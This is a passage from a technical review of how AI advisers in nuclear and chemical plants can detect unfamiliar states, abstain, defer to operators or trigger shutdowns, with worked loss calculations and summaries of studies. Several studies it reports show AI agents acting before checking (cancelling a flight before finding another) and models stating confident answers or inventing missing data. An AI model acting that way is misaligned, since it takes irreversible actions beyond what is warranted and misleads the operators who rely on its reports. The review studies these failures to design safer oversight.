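5. For each new case, report the model's estimate plus or minus q.

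The guarantee is:

probability that the true value is inside the range ≥ 1 − α

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 8°C and the model estimates 600°C, the reported range is 592 to 608°C. When the new case's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This argument works for any model, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

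The reliability of the software's error range depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new case could be swapped with any of the earlier ones without changing the probabilities. This is true if the 99 earlier cases and the new one are all drawn at random from the same pool, but a novel accident comes from outside that pool. If the 99 cases were slow leaks and a large pipe then breaks, the network's temperature prediction might be wrong by 80°C, but the software would still report a range of plus or minus 8°C.

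Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If accidents make up 1% of cases, the ranges could miss the true value in every accident and still contain it 90% of the time overall, as long as they contained it in 91% of routine cases. The number of cases can also be misleading, because a thousand readings from one accident are too similar to count as a thousand separate cases.

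The same ranking method can set the threshold for a novelty alarm. Engineers calculate each set-aside case's distance from the training data and set the alarm to sound when a new state's distance is larger than nearly all of them. The guarantee limits how often familiar states cause false alarms, but not how often the detector misses an unfamiliar one. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 set-aside cases.

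### A reactor controller that gives no warning

Some recent nuclear AI has no such detector. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. Given the present power and a target, the model outputs a position, starting time and speed for each of two groups of control rods. After training on 100,000 simulated examples, it brought the power within 5% of the target in 97.4% of 2,000 test runs and never missed by more than 10%.

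The model makes "point predictions without confidence bounds", so an operator sees six numbers that look equally definite whether or not the model has a sound basis for them. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that an ensemble could supply a confidence interval for each proposal.

A simple warning would have helped in the tests. According to the reported counts, the model moved both groups of rods at the same moment in all 52 runs that missed the 5% band. Such commands succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. A program that flagged every such command would have caught all the failures and interrupted 23 of the 1,948 successful runs. However, nobody could have written that rule before the tests revealed the pattern, and it might not apply outside the simulated conditions.

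The rods' starting positions pose a harder problem because the model does not receive them. They were the same in every training example and in all 2,000 of those runs. If the rods started somewhere else, the model's inputs would still look like its training data, and it would write the same command. A distance detector that read only those inputs would not flag the change, and an ensemble of similar models would probably agree. A detector therefore needs to monitor more of the plant than the model does.

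Lee and colleagues later trained a version that does receive the starting positions. It came within 5% of the target in 99.6% of runs from the usual positions and 90.3% of runs from reversed ones, where its largest error was 21.2%. Like the earlier version, it does not indicate which of its proposals are weak.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers

Distance from the training data is harder to define for a language-model adviser, because its input is text and its developer may not disclose that data. A simpler option is to prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

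*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a percentage confidence. The researchers measured how well the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random percentages would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

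The systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. The more accurate systems were no better at this than the less accurate ones. Some of the confidence percentages hardly varied, and Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Even with the best systems, if a hospital accepted only the most confident half of the answers, about 16% of those would be wrong.

A model's stated confidence still has some value. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy, 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet's confidence percentages were more informative. If human reviewers are right 90% of the time, a hospital would have to send them 29.6% of cases to reach 76% reliability with Sonnet, and 39.2% with GPT-5.4. A plant could use stated confidence to decide which maintenance answers an engineer should check first, but the signal is too weak to use for deciding whether a crew can skip checking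 a diagnosis.

Software can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If six of ten answers blame a stuck relief valve and four blame a broken pipe, the model's diagnosis is inconsistent. The software has to compare the answers by meaning, since two answers can describe the same fault in different words. The model also has to generate its answers with some randomness, because otherwise they would match whether or not they were right.

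Asking a model the same question ten times can detect unstable answers but not a firm misconception, which the model will repeat each time. Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer, so there is little reason to expect repeated answers from one model to be more independent. Ten answers also take more time or computing power than one, which matters if the crew has two minutes to act.

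### Abstention

Abstention means the AI declines to give an answer or recommendation. Developers can train for it by rewarding "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and abstaining earns c points. A model with probability p of being right scores higher on average by answering only if p is greater than c. If c is 0.8, the model should abstain unless it is more than 80% likely to be right.

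*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with an adjustable reward of this kind. A sentence in each prompt indicates the value of abstaining, from 0.2 to 0.8. A plant might set a high value during a disturbance and a lower one for routine searches. The model always abstains in the same words, so ordinary software can recognise the abstention and respond to it. The method still relies on the model estimating p well internally, which is hardest for questions unlike those in training.

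*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of abstention, gave 20 language models more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, alongside answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions lacked essential information, such as one that asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Others rested on a false premise or asked about things nobody knows.

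Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstention by 24% on average in the two models that the researchers compared with their original versions. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. In a control room, an AI adviser that is asked for a diagnosis but lacks a vital reading could assume a value for it.

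The reasoning models often wrote down doubts while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models have internal signals of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. This suggests that some of the information a detector needs is already inside the model. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain improved results without causing many unnecessary abstentions, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

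These models are now old, so newer results matter more. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, stop when they should. Each of the 263 tasks came in two versions. The agent should complete one version but stop in the other because of a single change, such as a failed tool, conflicting records or a risk that appears halfway through. An agent that always acts or always refuses can't get both versions of any task right.

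The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was a weak predictor of skill at stopping. Some agents stopped too late, for example by cancelling a flight before checking whether another was available. The equivalent in a plant would be closing a valve and only then reporting that the instructions were contradictory.

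In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, published results for eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. The models could always choose to abstain. The researchers asked each question with the right answer among the options, and again with a wrong answer in its place. Five of the eight models show the range of results:

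| Model | Abstained when the right answer was listed | Abstained when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The models differed greatly in how often they abstained, but removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only about five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable.

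Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is listed, which is harsh when a model cannot identify that answer. Their figures imply that when the right answer was listed and Astra chose an option, it was right about nine times in ten, while Terra, which always answered, was right only about half the time. Astra's abstentions were therefore useful. But when the right option was removed, Astra mostly chose a wrong option on the questions it had been getting right, although it should have abstained on nearly all of them. A plant adviser would face the same difficulty if the real fault were missing from the list it had learned.

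No expert checked the Arctic questions, and choosing an answer from a list differs from advising a crew. Some evidence suggests that tests of this general kind can predict how models behave in rare real situations. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' responses to invented concepts reliably predict their responses to rare real ones, but none of these tests used plant faults.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

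A detector can miss a state that is beyond the model's competence, or raise a false alarm in a state the model handles well. Because states beyond the model's competence are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can make a detector useless.

Suppose an AI gives wrong answers during one hour of the year, when the plant is in a state absent from the AI's training data. A detector checks it once a minute, or 525,600 times a year. At the rates LADDR achieved on the familiar pump failures, the detector would raise an alarm on 52 of the 60 checks in that hour. It would also raise about 33,000 false alarms over the rest of the year, or 91 a day, so only about one alarm in 640 would be genuine.

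The general formula is:

share of alarms that are genuine = dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

Here r is the share of time the AI is beyond its competence, d is the share of that time the detector catches, and f is the detector's false-alarm rate. In this example r is 1 in 8,760, or one hour a year.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in a year | Alarms in the dangerous hour | Share of alarms that are genuine |
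|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (LADDR on familiar failures) | 33,000 | 52 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 526 | 52 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 52 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of dangerous states. Improving d would hardly help, since more than 99% of alarms would still be false if a detector caught all 60 minutes but kept the 6.3% false-alarm rate. LADDR's 6.3% comes from accident data, so it would probably do better in steady operation, where training data is plentiful. How many false alarms a plant can tolerate depends on what each one triggers, such as a message, a switch to a simple controller or a shutdown.

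Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several consecutive alarms. If the errors were independent, requiring three would cut the false alarm rate from 6.3% to about 1 in 4,000, or roughly 130 a year. The detector would almost certainly still catch the dangerous hour, but at least two minutes later, which would be too late in a fast leak. The errors would also not be fully independent, because a harmless slow drift could push one reading after another outside the familiar range.

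The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to test. By the 3/p rule, showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent checks without a false alarm. At one check a minute, that is three weeks of normal running, or longer because readings taken minutes apart are too alike to be independent. The rate of missed alarms is much harder to test because the test situations must be new to the model. Engineers can create some by withholding whole types of accident from the training data. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one in ten would take about 30 such types without a miss, and thousands of readings from the same accident would count as little more than one test.

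## When handing over is better than deciding

An alarm from a detector means that the AI's answer may be unreliable, but the operator might not do better if they have too little time or find the situation just as confusing. Whether the AI should hand over therefore depends on how often the operator would be wrong and on the consequences of shutting the plant down instead.

### Chow's rule

The classic rule for declining to answer leaves the operator out. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best way for a pattern recognition system to trade errors against refusals. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a refusal costs c. Answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should refuse when:

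1 − p > c

If c is 0.2, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Training a model with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, as described earlier, gives the same threshold.

Engineers need accurate values of p mainly near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the system answers either way.

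The rule's weakness is that c is the same for every case. A plant could set c at 0.2 because its operators make the wrong decision 20% of the time on average, but they may be nearly perfect at recognising a failed transmitter and poor at finding a small hidden leak.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for handing over in Chow's rule with the expected error of the person who receives the case. They call this learning to defer. In their example, a model that looks for melanoma is bad at recognising the unpigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide even when its confidence is low. The model should also pass on cases it is fairly confident about if the doctor knows that illness well. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach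 is the special case in which the person's expected error never varies.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the condition for deferring when all errors cost the same:

probability that the AI is right ≤ probability that the person is right

Both probabilities are for the particular case, given what the AI can observe. If deferring has a cost of its own, engineers subtract it from the right-hand side. With invented figures and no such cost, the two approaches can give opposite answers:

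| Fault | AI is right | Operator is right | Chow's rule with c = 0.2 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden leak | 70% | 60% | Hand over | AI decides |
| Failed transmitter | 85% | 97% | AI decides | Hand over |

The operator may also have information that the AI lacks, such as a report phoned in by a colleague beside the pump. The AI then has to estimate how much this information would help the decision, without having seen it.

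When a diagnostic model is too simple to learn every kind of case, training it together with the deferral rule can let it concentrate on the cases that the operator finds difficult. Mozannar and Sontag show that the system can fail if the diagnostic model is instead trained by itself and then compared with a second model that predicts when the operator will be right, because the diagnostic model compromises across all kinds of cases.

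That specialisation has a drawback in a plant. If training leaves large pipe breaks to the operators because they recognise them easily, the model cannot catch one that a tired crew misses. It would be safer to train the model on every fault first and then train only the rule for when to defer, even if the model and operators together scored slightly lower in tests.

Either approach needs records of people's decisions in cases where the right answer is known. Hospitals have many such records, but plants have few accidents and would have to use simulator sessions. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag mostly did the same, on tasks such as labelling photographs and chest X-rays. Their work establishes the logic of deferral but gives no error rates for a control room.

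### A rule for plants

A plant can also go to a safe state, which learning to defer leaves out. A designer can include it by choosing whichever of three options has the lowest expected loss:

- **AI acts:** AI's error rate × cost of an accident
- **Handover:** cost of the handover + operator's error rate in the time available × cost of an accident
- **Safe state:** cost of shutting down

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines a general cost of deferral as a fixed amount plus the expert's error multiplied by a weight. The handover line has the same form.

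Suppose every wrong decision causes an accident, and that an accident counts as a loss of 100 units, a shutdown as 5 and a handover as 0.5. The AI is wrong 8% of the time. The operator is wrong 4% of the time with 20 minutes to decide, and 25% of the time with three minutes. These figures are illustrative.

| Option | Expected loss with 20 minutes | Expected loss with three minutes |
|---|---|---|
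| AI acts | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 |
| Handover | 0.5 + 0.04 × 100 = **4.5** | 0.5 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.5 |
| Safe state | 5 | **5** |

The AI should hand the decision to the operator if the operator has 20 minutes to make it, but if there are only three minutes, the plant should shut down. A designer who compared the AI only with the operator, and not with a shutdown, would have let the AI act in the three-minute case, because the AI is wrong about a third as often as a rushed operator.

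The 20-minute result is sensitive to the operator's error rate. Handover is better than shutdown only if that rate is below 4.5%, so shutdown would be better if the operator were wrong 5% of the time. The three-minute result depends more on the cost of shutting down. If that cost were 10 instead of 5, letting the AI act would be best. The cost should include any danger from the shutdown itself.

The operator's error rate rises as time runs short partly because some crews will not finish. In *NuHF-Claw*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) follow NRC guidance in treating the time a crew needs as a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a spread of 0.28. If half of crews need more than two and a half minutes, about 26% would need more than three minutes. Hardly any would need 20 minutes, so errors with that much time would come almost entirely from wrong decisions.

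A working protection system can reverse the result. Suppose it catches 99% of wrong decisions by tripping the reactor, with a loss of 5 each time, and the other 1% lead to an accident. The average loss from a wrong decision is then 5.95 instead of 100. Letting the AI act now has the lowest expected loss, at about 0.5, compared with 0.7 for handing over with 20 minutes left or 2.0 with three minutes left. It can therefore be reasonable to leave a fallible AI in charge of a well-protected process. The calculation no longer holds if the AI's mistake can also lead the crew to turn off the protective equipment.

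### When the operator's opinion cannot change the action

Even when operators know something the AI doesn't, consulting them may not help. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that consulting a person has value only if the answer could change which action is best.

Suppose the AI estimates a 40% chance that a leak is real. Ignoring a real leak would do 100 units of harm and shutting down would do 5, so the plant should shut down whenever the chance is above 5%. If even the most reassuring operator report would leave the chance at 10%, the plant should shut down anyway, and asking would only use up time.

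Now suppose the operator has a better instrument. Half the time its reading will lower the chance to 2%, and the other half it will raise it to 78%. If the chance falls to 2%, continuing to run has an expected loss of 2, which is 3 less than shutting down. This happens half the time, so consulting the operator reduces the expected loss by 1.5. That is more than the 0.5 that a handover adds, provided the plant can safely wait for the answer.

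Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using one AI model and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. When false positives and false negatives counted equally, the cases where a radiologist's opinion most improved the AI's prediction also tended to be those where it helped the decision most. When a false positive counted five times as much as a false negative, the radiologists' opinions had no estimated effect on decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and AI disagreed most, 97.4% of the opinions would not have changed the decision.

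The proof covers a fixed list of actions. If an operator might think of an action not on the list, as the supervisor who stopped the leak at Three Mile Island did, the calculation understates the value of consulting them. That is a good reason to involve people when there is time, but not to delay a shutdown while they think.

### Confidence that does not track error

All these rules rely on the AI's estimate of its own error rate. If the AI reports a 3% chance of error, its expected loss appears to be 3, so it acts instead of handing over to an operator who has 20 minutes. If it is actually wrong in 15% of such cases, the expected loss is 15, more than three times the loss from a handover.

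*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. Engineers at a plant could similarly require more confidence for a diagnosis of a small leak than for one of a failed transmitter if the AI tended to be overconfident about leaks. They would need enough test cases of each fault to detect that overconfidence.

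Raising the threshold can also make the remaining answers less accurate. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that a stricter threshold never lowers their accuracy if and only if the answers it removes are never more accurate on average than those it keeps. A system can fail to meet this condition when the world changes after training.

Doku showed this with a model that predicts how people will rate films. The confidence score was based on how many earlier ratings the model had for the person or the film. One test used people absent from the training data, and another used ratings made later than those in the training data. The table gives the model's typical error after it withheld its least confident predictions.

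| Predictions withheld | New people, confidence from number of ratings | Later ratings, confidence from number of ratings | Later ratings, confidence from agreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new people, the model's accuracy improved steadily as it withheld more predictions. For later ratings, it was less accurate when it withheld 25% than when it withheld none, because a long history is misleading if a person's tastes have changed. Disagreement among five models was a better signal for when to withhold, though accuracy still didn't improve with every increase in withholding.

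Film ratings differ greatly from plant diagnosis, but the same thing could happen to a model trained on thousands of readings from a new pump. As the pump wears, its readings may still look familiar even though they now mean something different. A confidence score based on the number of similar examples would stay high, and the AI would keep deciding cases it should hand over to operators.

Engineers can check for this by sorting test cases by the AI's stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. To support letting the AI act in the 20-minute example, they would need to show that its error rate is below 4.5% in the group where it proposes to act. By the 3/p rule, this takes about 67 independent cases without an error. That is manageable for common faults, but they would have to repeat the test as the plant aged.

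### Several handovers at once

The 4% error rate in the example is for an operator with one problem to solve. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats deferred cases as a queue, so the harm from adding another depends on how many are already waiting. Another handover can also cause mistakes in cases the crew has already accepted, and those mistakes should count as part of that harm.

Suppose three faults appear together and each requires a separate decision within the same 20 minutes. Even if the crew were still wrong only 4% of the time, three handovers would have a total expected loss of 13.5, compared with 5 for one shutdown that made all three faults harmless. If having less than seven minutes per fault raised the crew's error rate to 10%, the handovers' expected loss would be 31.5. An AI that applied the rule to each fault separately would hand over all three, because each handover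 would appear to have an expected loss of only 4.5, less than the 5 for a shutdown.

A quota can limit the load. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, consider a system that answers yes or no and can send a fixed number of cases to a reviewer. To get the most answers right, it should send the cases with probabilities closest to 50%. A perfect reviewer removes a 50% chance of error from a case at 50%, but only a 5% chance from one the system was 95% sure about, so each additional review tends to achieve less. Real reviewers make mistakes, though. The severity of errors also matters in a plant, where a case with a 5% chance of a core-damaging error should be reviewed before one with a 50% chance of a trivial error.

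*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes as their workload builds up. The system's designers set a minimum and a maximum share of cases to hand to the person. During training, the penalty for deferring rises if the system defers more than the maximum and falls if it defers less than the minimum.

A limit on how many cases the AI can hand over makes sense for a long shift of image checking, where difficult cases arrive at a fairly steady rate. In a plant, a serious accident could take the AI beyond its competence on many questions at once. A strict limit would then force it to decide the excess cases itself, when its answers were least reliable. It would be better to default to a safe state for those cases, or to hand them to another qualified person who is free.

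### Cases that are hard for everyone

An operator's average error rate can be badly misleading, because the AI hands over unusual cases. Suppose the AI hands over the hardest tenth of cases, and operators are wrong in 22% of those and 2% of the rest. Their average error rate is 4%, which would put the expected loss from a handover at 4.5. The actual expected loss would be 22.5, far more than that of a shutdown.

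*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) gives some idea of how experienced people perform in such cases. It re-analyses recordings of five crews of licensed operators, made in 2014 at the Halden programme's simulator in Norway. Each crew faced two emergencies in which following the written procedures was not enough. An expert with long experience of operating and training scored the crews' work from one to five.

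In one emergency, two of the plant's three steam generators were damaged. A steam generator passes heat from the reactor's coolant to a separate water system through thousands of thin tubes, and a broken tube lets radioactive coolant into that water. A small leak began in one generator after 12 minutes, and eight minutes later a tube ruptured in another. The rupture grew until it hid the effects of the small leak. The crews needed to isolate both generators, because opening the relief valves on either one would release radioactive steam outdoors.

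Only two of the five crews realised that both were damaged. The others attributed the radiation near the small leak to "shine", meaning radiation from the larger rupture nearby, which was a plausible explanation. All five crews released some radioactive material, one of them deliberately. The crews' average scores ranged from 2.7 to 4.7.

The highest-scoring crew kept several explanations open and spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators". It was the only crew to request information about the less damaged generator, follow up, and isolate that generator without prompting. Two other crews sent for samples but never followed up. In the lowest-scoring crew, the reactor operator and the technical adviser suggested several times testing for a second leak, but their supervisor disagreed and the crew dropped the idea.

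In the other emergency, coolant escaped through leaks that the crew could not isolate, and the procedures did not require anyone to look for them. Scores ranged from 2.0 to 4.0. The crew that had scored 4.7 with the steam generators averaged only 2.5 here, so a designer can't assume that a crew that handles one difficult fault well will do the same with another.

Andersen and colleagues found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. They suggest the procedures may have strengthened it, because crews that did not have to find the cause had less reason to look further. Crews that investigated beyond the procedures were generally no slower than the rest.

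The study is small and exploratory. No AI took part, so it can't show whether one would have found the second leak. The simulated plant was in a different country from the crews' own, which may have caused some of their mistakes. Three of the five crews missed the second leak, so the true miss rate for similar crews could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But even 15% is far above the 4.5% at which a shutdown becomes the better choice in the example.

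In both emergencies, however, shutting down the reactor stopped the chain reaction, but the crews still had to cool the plant and deal with the leaks. The option with a loss of 5 in the example was no longer available. When the AI and the crew are both likely to be wrong and no safe state is within reach, the plant needs actions that help under every plausible explanation, such as keeping the fuel cooled while someone takes a sample.

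### Information without a recommendation

An AI that is unsure of the diagnosis could still help by showing evidence without a recommendation. For example, it could show that radiation has risen near two steam generators and that nobody has yet taken a sample from one of them. With full abstention, the AI would display only a notice that no assessment is available.

One event in the simulator study supports showing operators the evidence. A crew that had concluded that only one generator was damaged promptly began to isolate the second after a field operator, played by the experimenters, reported radiation in both. The report contained no diagnosis or instruction. This is only one crew, and a colleague's report may carry more weight than a line on a screen.

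Showing a person information can also increase their error. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, measure the value of information as the person's expected error without it minus their expected error with it. Their software shows the information only when it estimates that this value is positive. If it can show information in only a limited number of cases, it chooses those with the highest estimated value.

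Suppose a rushed operator is wrong 25% of the time without the AI's evidence, 18% of the time with sound evidence, and 35% of the time with evidence from a faulty transmitter. Showing the evidence reduces errors on average only if it is at least 59% likely to be sound. An AI that abstains because it suspects a sensor should therefore withhold that sensor's readings or clearly mark them as suspect. If it abstains because sound readings fit two explanations, it has more reason to show them.

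In tests on benchmark datasets, this selective approach did better than always or never showing the information. Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two studies with people, comparing cases where the software chose to show the information with cases where participants chose to see it. Results were better or about equal when the software chose, depending on the task. People seemed less inclined to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had requested. Because the information in these studies was the AI's prediction, the studies do not show how people respond to evidence without a recommendation.

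The AI can also give a partial answer. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an adviser for a simulated formaldehyde plant that combines two models. One, based on expert knowledge, identifies the fault and gives a range for the control setting. The other, trained by reinforcement learning, calculates an exact value. If that value is outside the range, there is reason to doubt it, so the operator sees only the procedure and the range. This would not help if the adviser had identified the wrong fault, because the procedure and the range would both be wrong.

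A display without a recommendation can still be biased, because someone has to choose which readings to include. If the AI showed only the evidence for the larger rupture, it would steer the crew towards one damaged generator as surely as a written diagnosis would. Listing each plausible explanation with a reading that would rule it out would give the crew a reason to keep looking.

### Shifting authority when the operator is overloaded

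Some designers want the division of authority to change with the operator's condition. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict when an operator would fail, using plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions at the controls. In a scenario with a flood of alarms, its predictions were 95.8% accurate and often came well before the failure. They propose that when the model predicts a failure, the system should offer to carry out the recovery and proceed if the operator confirms.

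Under the expected-loss rule, moving a decision from an overloaded operator to the AI can be appealing. If overload raises the operator's error rate to 25% while the AI's stays at 8%, the move reduces the expected loss from 25 to 8. The AI can also adjust a valve faster than a person dealing with six other alarms.

But an alarm flood usually means that many things have gone wrong at once, so the situation may be unfamiliar to the AI too. If its error rate rose to 30%, the transfer would make matters worse. A prediction that the operator will fail is not evidence that the AI will succeed, so a designer needs the error rates of both under the same conditions. Even if the AI's error rate stayed at 8%, shutting down, with a loss of 5, would still be better in this example.

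Most of the model's warnings could also be false, despite the 95.8% figure. Suppose one operator in 50 would fail in an alarm flood, and the model is right 95.8% of the time both about those who would fail and about those who would cope. Only about a third of its warnings would then concern someone who was going to fail. The other offers to take over would interrupt operators who were coping.

Abbas and colleagues tested the prediction but not the transfer of control. Their 47 participants were students with little knowledge of chemical engineering, who probably fail more often and in different ways than trained operators. Participants with the AI's advice responded faster and reported less workload, but recovered the plant about as well as those without it. According to the paper's summary, the advice improved situational awareness (people's grasp of what was happening), but its comparison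 of the groups shows lower awareness with the AI. An operator who knows less about the state of the plant is less able to judge an offer to automate the recovery.

Xiao and colleagues propose the opposite response for nuclear control rooms. Their software simulates the operator's thinking to estimate workload, and a language model helps estimate the chance of human error. If the risk is low, the AI may give minor help with finding the right screen. If the software predicts overload or a high chance of error, the AI may only make suggestions, and the operator must approve each one before it is carried out.

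Restricting an unreliable AI prevents it from taking over during an emergency, but leaves a person who is already too busy with more to approve. Estimating human error can also take up to 150 seconds, most of the time available in the three-minute example. The trial used a gas-cooled reactor simulator and three graduate students, though the discussion of its results refers to six. It tested whether the software could predict how long tasks would take and how heavy the workload would feel, but not whether restricting the AI led to better decisions.

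A workload warning seems better suited to smaller changes. The AI could take over routine tasks that engineers had already tested under alarm-flood conditions, such as logging readings or holding a tank level. Abbas and colleagues also suggest sending the warning to a supervisor, who could reassign work without giving the operator another message to read. They note, however, that disclosing an operator's condition raises ethical questions.

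An operator may be too busy to answer an AI's offer to take over, so a designer who allows such offers has to decide in advance what happens if one goes unanswered. When a safe state is available, a shutdown is easier to justify than letting the AI proceed.

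## How operators respond to advice that is wrong or withheld

A handover rule can send the right decisions to the operators and still fail if they misjudge the AI's advice. They can misjudge it in three ways, and a remedy for one may make another more common.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The AI says the core is covered, and the crew cuts back emergency cooling |
| Missing what the aid did not flag | The AI reports one damaged steam generator, and the crew does not look for a second |
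| Rejecting good advice | The AI advises keeping the emergency pumps on, and the crew stops them |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. If a plant warns its operators that the AI is often wrong, they will probably accept incorrect advice less often, but they may also reject correct advice more often. An experiment therefore has to include both correct and incorrect advice to show whether a remedy improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious.

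The accuracy of people's final decisions does not, alone, show whether they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will follow every one of its errors. In many recent experiments, researchers therefore record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice. They then count how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

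### Correct advice at a simulated chemical plant

The experiments that most resemble a control room used the simulated formaldehyde plant mentioned earlier. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. The volunteers worked in four groups, each with more help than the one before:

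- an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures
- the same, with less important alarms filtered out
- filtered alarms, with the procedures on a screen
- filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser

The adviser detected faults early, warned of their consequences and showed a shortened procedure that changed with the state of the plant. The AI's effect is the difference between the last two groups, which otherwise had the same equipment.

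| Fault | The operator's task | Difference with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure controller on the methanol tank fails | Adjust the nitrogen flow by hand | Faster first action, faster recovery and fewer alarms |
| The main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow backup and regulate a pump | Faster first action and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings and milder consequences |
| Reactor cooling fails, causing a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator makes the repair | More alarms acknowledged, with no other significant difference |

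The AI made people faster in the two simpler scenarios but did not significantly change the share who failed in any of the three. Recovery time did not count in the alarm flood, because only the field operator could fix the fault.

Alarm filtering, a simpler aid, may have helped more in the flood, where participants who had it failed less often than those with the ordinary list. However, Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

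Neither Amazu and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues describe a scenario in which the AI gave wrong advice. Participants in the two studies faced the same faults and were probably in large part the same people. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested control setting as ideal and counted any departure from it as the participant's error. These experiments therefore measure the value of correct advice and provide no direct evidence about automation bias.

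Eye tracking showed that participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedure. Those who said they trusted it more also reacted faster. Faster reactions save time when the AI's diagnosis is correct, but would lead an operator to the wrong valve sooner if it were wrong. Some participants checked the AI's suggestions against the procedure, which might have caught an error, but the experiment didn't include any wrong suggestions.

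A nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise also found a benefit from a system that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The 32 graduate students in the experiment made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with the system.

### Wrong recommendations in medical emergencies

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, deliberately included wrong advice in a test of 35 doctors and other medical staff trained to treat serious injuries. In each of 12 simulated cases, based on real injured children, participants decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, and participants could answer until 30 seconds after it finished.

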